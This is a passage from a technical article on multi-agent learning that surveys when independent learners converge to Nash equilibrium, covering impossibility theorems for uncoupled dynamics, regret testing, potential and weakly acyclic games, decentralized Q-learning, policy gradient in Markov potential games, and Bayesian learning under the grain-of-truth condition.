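and similarly for the others. The nine weights form the Jacobian matrix $J$. Its diagonal entries, $J_{11}$, $J_{22}$ and $J_{33}$, measure how each player responds to its own deviation, and the argument so far shows that all three are zero.

Certain patterns of deviation keep their shape and grow or shrink as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $J$. A three-by-three matrix has three eigenvalues. If $\lambda$ is complex, the pattern also rotates, and the real part of $\lambda$ gives the rate of growth. Play returns to equilibrium at an exponential rate after every small disturbance only if all three real parts are negative. But the eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is zero, so the real parts can't all be negative. Either some real part is positive or all three are zero. Complex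 eigenvalues come in pairs, so at least one of the three is real, and if all the real parts were zero, this eigenvalue would be zero. Hart and Mas-Colell's definition of a convergent rule excludes a zero eigenvalue. So at least one real part is positive, some deviations grow, and the rule doesn't converge.

Changing $a^2$ and $a^3$ together shows that player 1 doesn't respond to player 3's deviation either, which leaves only three entries in the matrix:

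$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & c_1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & c_2 \\ c_3 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda^3 = c_1c_2c_3 .$$

Under gradient ascent, player 1's speed is $1-2x^2$, where $x^2$ is player 2's probability, so each $c$ is −2 and the eigenvalues are −2 and $1 \pm i\sqrt3$. If all three players deviate by the same amount, they return to 1/2 together. Any other deviation has a part that spirals outward, growing by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time.

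The payoffs in the proof can be as close to Jordan's as we like, so knowing the others' payoffs to within 1% wouldn't help. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a two-player example in which each player chooses a point in a disc.

The theorem assumes that the rule is smooth, so that these derivatives exist, and deterministic. The rule must also depend only on the current state, which can be the players' strategies or, as in fictitious play, running averages of their past moves. The theorem further assumes that a convergent rule approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast from nearby. It concerns rules meant to work in every game near Jordan's. In a zero-sum game, a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own, so convergence there doesn't contradict the theorem.

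### Remembering where the others were

A player who remembers the others' earlier strategies can see which way they are moving, which gives some information about their payoffs. In "higher-order" rules, each player keeps extra variables for this purpose. Suppose each player in Jordan's game forecasts the others' probabilities a time $\gamma$ ahead by extrapolating from their current rate of change, then follows its gradient against that forecast. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, and for $\gamma$ between 1/4 and 1 all three have negative real parts, so play settles. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) attributes the obstacle in the 2003 theorem to the combination of uncoupled rules and standard order.

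Higher-order gradient rules don't restore a general guarantee. Toonsi and Shamma (2023) studied these rules in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, focusing on isolated equilibria in which every player uses all its actions. They showed that for each game with such an equilibrium, some rule converges to it from nearby, but every rule fails in some game whose only equilibrium is of this kind. Someone who knows the game can therefore choose a rule that works, but no rule chosen in advance works for all games.

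### Random search with two rounds of memory

Players could also try actions at random until they reach an equilibrium and then stop. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each can check only whether its own action is a best response. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) examines how much players must remember to reach equilibrium when they see one another's actions and may randomise.

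One round isn't enough. In the game below, the only equilibrium in fixed actions is (C, C).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every cell at least one player is already playing a best response. Uncoupledness again forces that player to stay put, because the opponent's payoffs might make this cell the only equilibrium, and moving would then be a mistake. If neither player is at C, at most one of them can move, so they can't both reach C at once. If exactly one is at C, the other is already playing a best response and won't move. Play therefore never reaches (C, C) from any other cell.

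With two rounds of memory, a very simple rule reaches an equilibrium in fixed actions with probability 1 in every game that has one:

1. If everyone played the same actions in the last two rounds, and your action was a best response to the others', play it again.
2. Otherwise, choose among all your actions with equal probability.

Suppose the players choose (A, B) and then (C, C). The two rounds differ, so both players randomise, even though they have just played an equilibrium. With probability 1/9 they choose (C, C) again. The last two rounds then match and both players are playing best responses, so they play (C, C) forever. If they had instead played (A, B) twice, the column player would repeat B, but the row player, who earned 0, would choose at random. With probability 2/3 the row player would pick something other than A, and both players would randomise in the following round because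 the last two rounds would differ.

Players therefore know to test when play repeats, and they can infer from a break in the repetition that somebody's test failed. From any starting point, they have some chance of locking in an equilibrium within three rounds, so they eventually do, though this can take a very long time in large games.

Learning equilibria in mixed strategies takes more memory. The players can look for a block of $K$ rounds that repeats exactly and test whether the frequencies in the block form an approximate equilibrium. This makes the long-run frequencies of play converge, but Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if players remember only a fixed number of recent rounds, the probabilities they use in each round can't always converge. Any run of moves with positive probability will eventually recur by chance, and a player who sees it can't tell which of two games it is in. The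 players can solve this by storing a successful block permanently and using its frequencies from then on.

### Regret testing

The two-round rule requires players to observe one another's actions, but Foster and Young's regret testing is radically uncoupled, meaning that players respond only to their own past actions and payoffs. They represent a player's mixed strategy as the mix of tickets in a hat, each ticket marked with an action.

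1. A day consists of $s$ rounds. In each round the player draws a ticket, takes the action on it, and puts the ticket back.
2. Occasionally a telephone call interrupts, and the distracted player chooses an action uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the day the player compares its average payoff off the phone with the average payoff of each action it took while on the phone.
4. If some action did better by more than a tolerance $\tau$, the player picks a new hat at random, with every possible hat having some chance. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

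The phone calls are experiments that let the player estimate its regret without seeing the opponent. For any finite two-player game and any $\varepsilon$, the parameters can be set so that, at each sufficiently late date, play is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The proof compares the chances of entering and leaving equilibrium. Near an equilibrium, a player changes hats only if an unlucky sample makes another action look better, which becomes exponentially less likely as the day gets longer. The chance of finding the equilibrium from elsewhere doesn't shrink in this way. If the days are long enough, the players spend nearly all their time near equilibrium, although they never know they have arrived and sometimes leave again. With two actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Foster and Young's sufficient conditions imply days of about $7\times10^{17}$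 rounds.

The result on fixed memory does not apply to regret testing because a player's current mixed strategy depends on an earlier random draw, which nobody could reconstruct from the last $s$ rounds. Its convergence is also weaker, since play can leave equilibrium. If the players tighten the procedure's settings slowly enough, the probability that play is far from equilibrium goes to zero in every finite two-player game. Germano and Lugosi modified the procedure so that mixed strategies converge with probability 1 in general finite games.

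Babichenko shows that no completely uncoupled rule makes play settle with probability 1 at an exact pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one, though this is possible for approximate equilibria.

### Whether random search is learning

Under the two-round rule, a player learns nothing from failed attempts but still counts as an independent learner. After a million rounds of searching, the player is no more likely to find an equilibrium in the next few rounds than at the start.

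Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, suggests that such players do learn in one sense, because their behaviour ends up at equilibrium "more or less by accident", as if they had been predicting and optimising. Foster and Young also point out that a player using regret testing can nearly always switch to the action that did best that day, as long as it occasionally picks a hat at random. This is closer to ordinary trial and error than a blind search is, but the guarantee still depends on the random picks.

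Hart and Mas-Colell distinguish adaptation from experimentation, and their example suggests that it is hard to do without experimentation. Suppose a player in Jordan's game must never choose the action with the lowest current payoff. This seems a minimal requirement for a sensible learner, but with two actions it forces a best response every time, and best responses cycle. These results show that uncoupled players can find an equilibrium if they keep trying all their actions, but they give little reason to expect the same of agents that improve by small steps, as most reinforcement learners do.

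### Why correlated equilibrium is easier

Adaptive rules do much better when the target is correlated equilibrium. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced regret matching, in which a player switches from its current action to another with probability proportional to how much better it would have done by using the other action instead. If every player follows this rule, the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1.

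The definition of correlated equilibrium explains why this doesn't take knowledge of the others' payoffs. A distribution $\mu$ over joint actions qualifies if, for every player $i$ and every pair of actions $j$ and $k$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(j,a_{-i})\left[u_i(k,a_{-i}) - u_i(j,a_{-i})\right] \le 0 .$$

Each of these conditions involves only one player's payoffs. It requires that the player have nothing to gain by replacing $j$ with $k$, so each player can satisfy its own conditions by eliminating its own regrets. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players' actions to be independent of each other. Regrets do not measure this independence, and players who respond to a shared history often end up with correlated actions.

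In their 2003 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell summed this up, not entirely seriously, as a "Coordination Conservation Law": if the equilibrium concept doesn't involve coordination, the learning process must. This is a useful summary but not a theorem. The two-round rule fits it well, since its players coordinate by waiting for a repetition. Regret testing fits less well, because its players don't observe each other and needn't revise on the same day. They coordinate only in that each keeps its strategy fixed long enough for the other to measure its own payoffs.

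### When the players know all the payoffs

Milionis and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem in 2023 that applies even to rules that use everyone's payoffs, so uncoupledness isn't the only obstacle. They assume that the rule is deterministic and continuous, and that play starting at a Nash equilibrium stays there. Their definition of convergence requires a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. This number must fall whenever play is not at an equilibrium, and it must be the same for all equilibria in one connected set.

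The proof uses a two-player game in which each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed loop. Suppose a suitable height function exists, so that all play runs downhill to the loop. The region below a low enough height is then a thin tube around the loop, and the rule would continuously squeeze the whole strategy space into it. This kind of squeeze can't create a hole, but the tube has a hole through the middle and the strategy space has none. So no such height function exists, and no rule converges in this sense.

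Learning dynamics can converge to an equilibrium from every starting point and still fail the height requirement. For example, suppose every point on the rim of a disc is an equilibrium and every interior point moves straight up until it reaches the rim. Paths that begin near the bottom of the rim end at the top, so the bottom would have to be higher than the top, although all rim points must have the same height. This convergence is also fragile, because small errors could carry play around the rim from the top to the bottom, where another error would start it upwards again. The theorem therefore excludes convergence that survives small errors. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, note that rules that "just converge" do exist for this game.

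A second limitation is that a loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Games with such coincidences are called degenerate, and randomly drawn payoffs almost never produce such games. Milionis and colleagues extended their result to a set of games that random draws have a positive probability of producing, but only by using approximate equilibria and assuming that play stops at every one of them, including those where a player could still gain a little. The theorem also doesn't cover learning rules that involve randomness.

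In nondegenerate games, convergent rules exist. The players can pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it, slowing to a stop if they meet another on the way. Biggar and colleagues argue that the obstacle in these games is computation. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known fast algorithm. They show how to search a given line for equilibria quickly, so if the players could easily compute even one step of the straight-line rule, they could extend that step into a line and search it to find the equilibrium. A fast version of the rule would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. Biggar and colleagues prove similar results for two other families of rules.

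They conjecture that the same is true of every convergent rule, but the general case is harder because a rule might take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium. Even if each step were easy to compute, equilibria wouldn't necessarily be easy to find. They also show that a common method of proof is unlikely to work. Suppose someone tries to find an equilibrium by querying a supposedly convergent rule for its next step at a manageable number of points. An adversary can answer with the steps of an ordinary rule that the questioner could have computed anyway, then define the rule everywhere else so that it converges. If PPAD is hard, then in some games these answers won't help the questioner find an equilibrium.

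## Games in which independent learners do settle

The impossibility results apply to learning rules that must work in every game. In some kinds of game, an agent can learn enough from its own payoffs to make up for what it doesn't know about the other agents' payoffs, and fairly ordinary learners converge to equilibrium.

Dominance-solvable games are the simplest case. An action is strictly dominated if another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other agents do. A game is dominance-solvable if deleting dominated actions, then any that become dominated as a result, eventually leaves each agent with one action. Suppose the row player always earns more from A than from B, while the column player only wants to match the row player. At first the column player has no dominated action. But the row player can learn to play A from its own payoffs alone, and from then on A is better for the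 column player too. Naive Q-learning looked circular because each agent needed the others to settle first, but here the row player can settle before the column player does. The number-guessing game can be solved in much the same way. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so nobody has a reason to pick a higher number. Once everyone stays at or below 67, nobody has a reason to pick more than about 44, and so on down to 0.

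### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, each agent's payoffs determine the other's. Ozdaglar and colleagues review why fictitious play settles in these games. In a continuous-time version, each agent's strategy $\pi^i$ moves steadily towards its current best response $a_*^i$. Let

$$V = \max_{a^1} r^1(a^1,\pi^2) + \max_{a^2} r^2(\pi^1,a^2).$$

The agents' current payoffs cancel, so $V$ is also the total they could gain by switching to best responses. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. As the strategies move,

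$$\frac{dV}{dt} = r^1(a_*^1,a_*^2) + r^2(a_*^1,a_*^2) - V .$$

The first two terms sum to zero, so $V$ shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. In Shapley's game they sum to 1 throughout the cycle, so the argument fails. Fictitious play takes smaller and smaller steps, so it follows the continuous path increasingly closely. Only the beliefs settle, though, and the agents need something like the optimistic step for their current strategies to settle too.

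Agents that see only their own payoffs can get a similar result with individual Q-learning, which Leslie and Collins proposed in 2005. Each agent estimates the payoff of each action and favours actions with high estimates, but gives every action some probability. It also divides its learning rate by the probability of the action it took, so that estimates for rare actions adjust as quickly, on average, as the others. In repeated two-player games with zero-sum or identical payoffs, the strategies converge to an approximate equilibrium, provided the estimates stay bounded.

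### Potential games: three drivers and two roads

In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent $i$ changes its action from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ and the others stay put,

$$\Phi(a_i',a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i,a_{-i}) = u_i(a_i',a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) .$$

Suppose three drivers choose between road A, where $k$ drivers each face a delay of $k$ minutes, and road B, where the delay is $2k$ minutes. The potential is the sum of the delays the drivers would meet on arrival if they joined each road one at a time. If all three take A, the potential is $1+2+3=6$. Drivers want short delays, so in this game a switch that shortens a driver's own delay lowers the potential.

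| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Delay on A | Delay on B | Potential | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 12 | 18 |

If all three start on A and one moves to B, that driver's delay falls from 3 to 2 and the potential falls from 6 to 5. Now nobody gains by moving, because the driver on B would have a delay of 3 on A, and either driver on A would have a delay of 4 on B.

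The potential falls only by what the moving driver saves, so it differs from the total delay, which falls by 3 in this move. One driver's improvement can make another driver worse off, but it always lowers the potential. There are only eight ways to assign the drivers to the roads, so improvements made one at a time must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. The drivers don't need to know one another's delays or that a potential exists.

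The argument fails if the drivers move simultaneously. With everyone on A, each driver expects a delay of 2 minutes on B, so all three switch and get a delay of 6. Each then expects a delay of 1 on A, so all three switch back. They keep switching roads forever, with an average delay of 4.5 minutes instead of 2. The same happens if they start with one driver on A and two on B, because both drivers on B move to A at once.

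Staggered updates prevent this. If only one driver reconsiders at a time, the group reaches equilibrium in at most two moves from any starting point, but somebody has to decide whose turn it is.

Inertia also leads the drivers to equilibrium, without any agreement about turns. A driver who would gain by switching stays put with some probability, say one half. When all the drivers are on A, there is a 3/8 chance that exactly one moves, which would put them in equilibrium in the next round. From every other arrangement that isn't an equilibrium, the chance of reaching one in the next round is also at least 3/8. Starting from all on A, the drivers take 2.4 rounds on average to reach equilibrium.

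The drivers can also take small steps. Let driver $i$ take road B with probability $p_i$ and follow gradient ascent with step size $\eta$:

$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + \eta\left[1 - 3(p_j + p_k)\right],$$

where the bracket is the expected delay on A minus the expected delay on B, and each probability stays between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 1$, drivers who all start on A swing exactly as before. With $\eta = 0.05$, their probabilities rise smoothly to 1/6, which is a mixed equilibrium. It is unstable for the same reason as the one in Jordan's game, because no driver corrects its own deviation. Any difference between two drivers' probabilities grows by a factor of $1+3\eta$ per round, so unless there are exact ties, one driver ends up on B and the other two on A. Each driver's gradient is also the gradient of the expected potential with respect to that driver's strategy (with the sign reversed, since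 these are delays). The three drivers therefore act together like a single learner going downhill on one function, which can't take them round in a circle.

### Weakly acyclic games

Learners can settle even if best responses sometimes cycle. A game is weakly acyclic if agents can reach an equilibrium from every combination of fixed actions by switching one at a time, each to a best response that strictly improves its payoff. For example, matching pennies becomes weakly acyclic if the row player has a third action, "leave", which pays the row player 1 and the column player 0. A row player who is losing then has two best responses, to turn the coin over or to leave. Play cycles if the row player always turns the coin over, but once it leaves, neither player can gain by changing actions.

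Agents reach equilibrium in such games if they combine inertia with a random choice among their best responses. Let $L$ be enough rounds to follow a path to equilibrium from any starting point. The agents then have at least some probability $p > 0$ of reaching equilibrium within $L$ rounds, wherever they start. After $mL$ rounds, the chance that they have not reached it is at most $(1-p)^m$. In the example, with inertia of one half and an even choice between the two best responses, a losing row player takes six rounds on average to leave. This process resembles the random search in the two-round rule, but agents move only when they would gain.

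*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) lists potential games and dominance-solvable games as special cases of weakly acyclic games when there are no states. Ordinary matching pennies, which has no equilibrium in fixed actions, isn't weakly acyclic, and neither is the three-action game in which one-round memory failed.

### Why a potential in every state isn't enough

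In a Markov game, actions also affect which state comes next. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defines a Markov potential game by applying the potential condition to policies and long-run returns. For each starting state, there must be a function of the joint policy such that, when any one agent alone changes its policy, the function changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected discounted return.

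A two-state example shows that being a Markov potential game is a stronger condition than having a potential in every state. In state 0, agent A earns 2 and agent B earns nothing, whatever they do. In state 1, the payoffs are reversed. Because the rewards within each state are constant, each state is trivially a potential game. But the agents' choices determine which state comes next. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the state stays the same if the choices match and changes if they differ. In state 0, A gains from matching and B gains from differing, and in state 1 these roles are reversed, so the agents are playing matching pennies over the next state. This game has no equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. Every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, so this game can't be one.

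A game can lack an exact potential even when its agents have the same goal, because their policies affect how long they stay in each state. Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a zero-sum state if a later state gives each agent what the other earned.

A game is a Markov potential game if every state is a potential game and the agents' actions don't affect the transitions. It is also one if all agents receive identical rewards, whatever the transitions. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes that Markov potential games with finitely many states are weakly acyclic, so methods for weakly acyclic games also apply to them.

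### Holding policies still for long phases

Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm makes the environment stationary for long enough that Q-learning works. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own costs, and may not know that other agents exist. It proceeds in phases:

1. During a phase, the agent keeps one baseline policy, but with a small probability $\rho$ it takes a random action instead.
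2. It runs ordinary Q-learning throughout the phase.
3. At the end, it lists the policies that its estimates put within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best. If its baseline is on the list, it keeps it.
4. Otherwise it keeps the baseline anyway with some probability (inertia), or picks a policy from the list at random. It then resets its estimates and starts the next phase.

No agent changes its baseline policy during a phase, so the single-agent guarantee for Q-learning applies again, and each agent learns a near-best response to the others' policies. Over many phases, the group approximately follows the best-response process with inertia. Regret testing also relied on long periods of fixed behaviour, but its players then chose new strategies at random.

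The game must be weakly acyclic, every state must be reachable from every other by some sequence of joint actions, and $\rho$ and $\delta$ must be small enough. If every phase is long enough, then in each late phase the agents' baseline policies form an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the phase lengths grow fast enough, the baseline policies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1. The agents can't work out how small $\rho$ and $\delta$ must be, because that depends on the whole game. They also need a common clock so that their phases begin and end together.

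The guarantee doesn't cover which equilibrium the agents will reach. Arslan and Yüksel simulate a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state is a noisy signal of whether both players cooperated last time. If the players are patient and the signal is reliable enough, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so is defecting in every state. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2021), Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel point out that even in a team with identical costs, the algorithm can settle on an equilibrium arbitrarily worse than the best one. In their modified version, each agent uses its recent costs to estimate the lowest cost it could achieve. They prove that agents with common interests then reach a team-optimal policy.

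### Two speeds of learning in zero-sum Markov games

Matching pennies over states is no longer a problem when treated as a zero-sum game. In the two-state example the rewards always add up to 2, so subtracting 1 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing the incentives. Its equilibrium is for both agents to randomise evenly in both states. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for two-player games of this kind. The method requires no phases, and each agent sees only the state and its own actions and rewards.

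The difficulty is that the agents are in effect playing a different game in each state, and the payoffs of these games include the value of wherever play goes next. Those values change as the agents learn, so the proof for repeated zero-sum games doesn't carry over directly. Sayin and colleagues have each agent learn two things at different speeds. In state $s$ the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a) \propto e^{\hat q(s,a)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much it experiments. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates

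$$\hat q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat q(s,a) + \frac{\alpha}{\pi(a)}\left[r + \gamma \hat v(s') - \hat q(s,a)\right],$$

$$\hat v(s) \leftarrow \hat v(s) + \beta\left[\sum_{b}\pi(b)\,\hat q(s,b) - \hat v(s)\right].$$

The first line is individual Q-learning with the value of the next state added. The full method also caps the step $\alpha/\pi(a)$ at 1. Both step sizes shrink as the agent revisits a state, but $\beta$ shrinks faster. For example, if $\alpha = c^{-0.6}$ and $\beta = c^{-1}$ after $c$ visits, the action estimates update about 40 times as fast as the state values by the ten-thousandth visit.

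Because the values $\hat v$ move so slowly, the game in each state looks almost fixed, and the agents have time to approach its equilibrium. The values $\hat v$ then move gradually towards those of that equilibrium. These updates approximate Shapley's 1953 procedure for solving zero-sum Markov games. Each round of that procedure shrinks the error by the discount factor $\gamma$.

Each agent forms its own estimates, and the two agents' estimates needn't sum to zero while they are learning. The proof therefore subtracts a multiple of this mismatch from $V$ and shows that the mismatch goes to zero.

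If the agents visit every state infinitely often, the step sizes shrink suitably and the estimates stay bounded, the state values and a weighted average of each agent's strategies end up close to equilibrium with probability 1. The error is proportional to the temperature $\tau$ and grows steeply as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but it disappears if the agents lower $\tau$ slowly enough. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound how long convergence takes. An agent using the method also converges to a best response if its opponent settles on a fixed strategy, whatever method the opponent uses.

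### Independent policy gradient in Markov potential games

Leonardos and colleagues showed that gradient ascent converges in Markov potential games for the same reason it does for the three drivers. Each agent takes a small step in the direction that raises its own expected return, and together these steps form a gradient step on the potential.

The proof has two parts. First, the potential is smooth enough that a small step always increases it unless the agents are at a stationary point, where no small change of policy helps. The potential is also bounded, so the steps must eventually become tiny. Second, if the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which a policy that no small change can improve is optimal, provided every state carries some weight. A stationary point of the potential is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though it may not be the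 potential's highest point.

With exact gradients, the agents reach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium within a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If they estimate gradients from experience, the bound is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$. Both results guarantee that at least one joint policy in the run is an approximate equilibrium, but not that the last one is. Fox and colleagues proved in 2022 that the current policies themselves converge under a variant called natural policy gradient, as recounted in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026).

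Leonardos and colleagues also ran an experiment with eight agents choosing among four locations. Agents earn more when more of them choose the same location, but if more than four do, everyone moves from the "safe" state to a "distancing" state with much lower rewards. They return to the safe state only when no location has more than two agents. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split four and four between the two best locations in the safe state, and two to each location in the distancing state. Their learning rate was 0.0001, several thousand times larger than the theory allows. At 0.001, they did not converge consistently.

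Estimating a gradient usually takes a simulator or some coordination between agents. *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoids both with a method in which each agent sees only the state and its own payoffs. Like Sayin and colleagues' method, it learns at two speeds, but in the opposite order, with action values changing fast and policies slowly. Each agent can therefore evaluate its actions while the others' policies hardly change. The policies then move gradually towards better actions, and the potential rises. The convergence guarantee is also asymptotic, and convergence to approximate equilibria requires further assumptions about the potential and the set of equilibria.

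### Near-potential and partially observed games

Real payoffs rarely satisfy the potential condition exactly. Suppose one of the three drivers has a slower car, with a delay of $2.1k$ on road B. This driver's gain from switching then differs from the change in the potential by up to 0.3 minutes. A Markov α-potential game allows such a mismatch, up to $\alpha$, in the agents' long-run returns.

Etesami bounds the average amount by which agents in such games fall short of equilibrium over $T$ steps. If the agents learn in phases, holding their policies fixed while they collect data, the part of the bound that depends on $T$ falls as $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If they update after every step, it falls as $T^{-2/15}$. Halving that part takes 16 times as many steps with phases and about 180 times as many without them. These are upper bounds, so actual learning may be faster. Other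 parts of the bound do not shrink as $T$ grows, and they depend on $\alpha$, on any bias in the agents' estimates, and on how strongly one agent's action affects the transitions.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, drop the assumption that agents see the state. Each agent has its own hidden state, which only its own actions influence, and the agents affect one another through rewards. With such transitions, the underlying game is a Markov potential game if the rewards at every step have a potential. Each agent bases its actions on its last $m$ observations and actions. This short memory is sufficient if the relevance of older information fades exponentially, because the game played with short memories is then close to a potential game. The agents reach an approximate equilibrium without communicating,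 and the complexity of learning doesn't grow exponentially with their number. It is quasi-polynomial, which is worse than polynomial but much better than exponential.

Returns don't have to be sums of rewards either. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends the policy-gradient guarantee to potential games in which agents have objectives such as imitating an expert or covering an area evenly. With exact gradients, the number of updates needed is again proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

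Separate transitions do not ensure convergence the way a potential does. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, Etesami (2026) studies agents who each control their own state but have arbitrary rewards. Their average regret falls as $T^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which gives only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. To show that the agents' current policies approach a Nash equilibrium, he also has to assume variational stability, which in effect requires their gradients to point towards the equilibrium on balance.

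### How common these structures are

Games with an exact potential are rare among all possible games. If agents in such a game change their actions one at a time and end up back at their original actions, the gains and losses they each get from their own changes must add up to zero in total. Randomly drawn payoffs almost never satisfy this condition, just as they almost never produce a zero-sum game.

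Weak acyclicity is much less fragile because it depends only on which actions are better. In a random game with two agents and two actions each, the four single-agent moves form a square, and each is an improvement in exactly one direction. Only two of the 16 combinations of directions form a cycle, so 7/8 of these games are weakly acyclic. This is a poor guide to larger games, though, since Pangallo and colleagues found that best-response cycles dominate when games are complicated and competitive.

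These structures are more common in systems that people design. An engineer who gives every controller in a network the same cost function creates a team game, which is both a potential game and weakly acyclic. Maheshwari and colleagues list congestion and electricity demand management as other applications of Markov potential games, and Jordan and Kamgarpour add wireless networks and multi-robot control. Designers have good reason to choose payoffs with such a structure if they can, because finding an equilibrium in a general Markov game is computationally hard.

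When agents belong to different owners, no one sets all their payoffs together. The two shops that reset their prices every hour may still be playing something close to a potential game. If each shop's sales fall linearly with its own price and rise linearly with the other's, a single function describes both shops' incentives, up to a constant factor for each shop. But if stock runs down, current prices affect the game the shops play later, and having a potential in every state is no longer enough to guarantee that they settle. The shops' software can learn without knowing any of this. Anyone relying on a guarantee must check that its conditions hold, which generally requires knowing both shops' payoffs, how the state changes, and what learning rule each program uses.

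## Agents that predict one another with Bayesian beliefs

Most of the learners described so far react to past payoffs and treat the other agents as fixed, or nearly fixed, while they learn. A Bayesian agent can allow for opponents that learn too. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might follow over the whole repeated game, including strategies that react to its own moves. After each round it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then plays a best response to its current beliefs, discounting future payoffs by a factor $\gamma$ per round.

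In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose each player thinks the other either defects in every round or plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the opponent defects and then defecting forever. If a player gives grim trigger probability $w$, then playing grim trigger is worth $30w + 9(1-w)$ and always defecting is worth $14w + 10(1-w)$, so grim trigger is better if $w$ is above 1/17. Either way, the player's best response is a strategy that its opponent considered possible. If both players start with $w$ above 1/17, they cooperate forever. If only one does, that player earns nothing in the first round and both defect from then on.

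### The grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved a general result of this kind for infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see one another's actions. The central condition, called the "grain of truth", is that each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. If this holds and every player best responds to its beliefs, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is, with probability 1, a time after which play closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

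To see why predictions become accurate, let $\sigma(h)$ be the probability that the opponent's true strategy produces the moves in history $h$, given the player's own moves. Let $\xi(h)$ be the probability the player's prior assigned to the same moves. The prior is a weighted average over strategies, and if the true one has weight $w$, then

$$R(h) = \frac{\xi(h)}{\sigma(h)} \ge w .$$

The expected next value of $R$ is never more than its current value. A positive quantity with this property converges with probability 1, and here the limit can't be zero because $R$ never falls below $w$. The player's forecast probability for any further moves $h'$, divided by their true probability, is $R(hh')/R(h)$. Once $R$ has nearly stopped changing, this ratio is close to 1, so the forecasts are nearly right for the whole future, not just the next round.

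A related argument bounds the total error. If the opponent has two actions, the expected sum of the squared errors in the player's one-round forecasts is at most $\tfrac12\ln(1/w)$. If $w$ is one in a thousand, the player should expect at most about 345 rounds in which its forecast is off by more than 0.1. Reducing $w$ to one in a million only doubles this limit. The bound doesn't restrict when those rounds occur, so they could be far apart.

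If every player predicts the future accurately and best responds to its predictions, the players are close to equilibrium, except that a player may be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. For example, it may cooperate forever because it wrongly believes that the other player would never forgive a defection. Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by replacing the strategies at unreached histories with what the players believe would happen there. This gives an approximate equilibrium with almost the same path of play, so the theorem applies only to the players' actual behavior.

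The equilibrium is also for the repeated game, and it can be very different from the equilibrium of a single round. Two grim-trigger players who cooperate forever are in equilibrium, although cooperation is never a best response in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether the players end up with 3 a round or 1, which in the example depends on their priors.

This guarantee resembles one for uncoupled learning because no player needs to know the others' payoffs. However, each player's prior must already give weight to the strategies the others choose, and those strategies are best responses, which depend on the others' payoffs. This raises the question of whether players can have such priors without being close to equilibrium before they start.

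### Best responses that nobody expected

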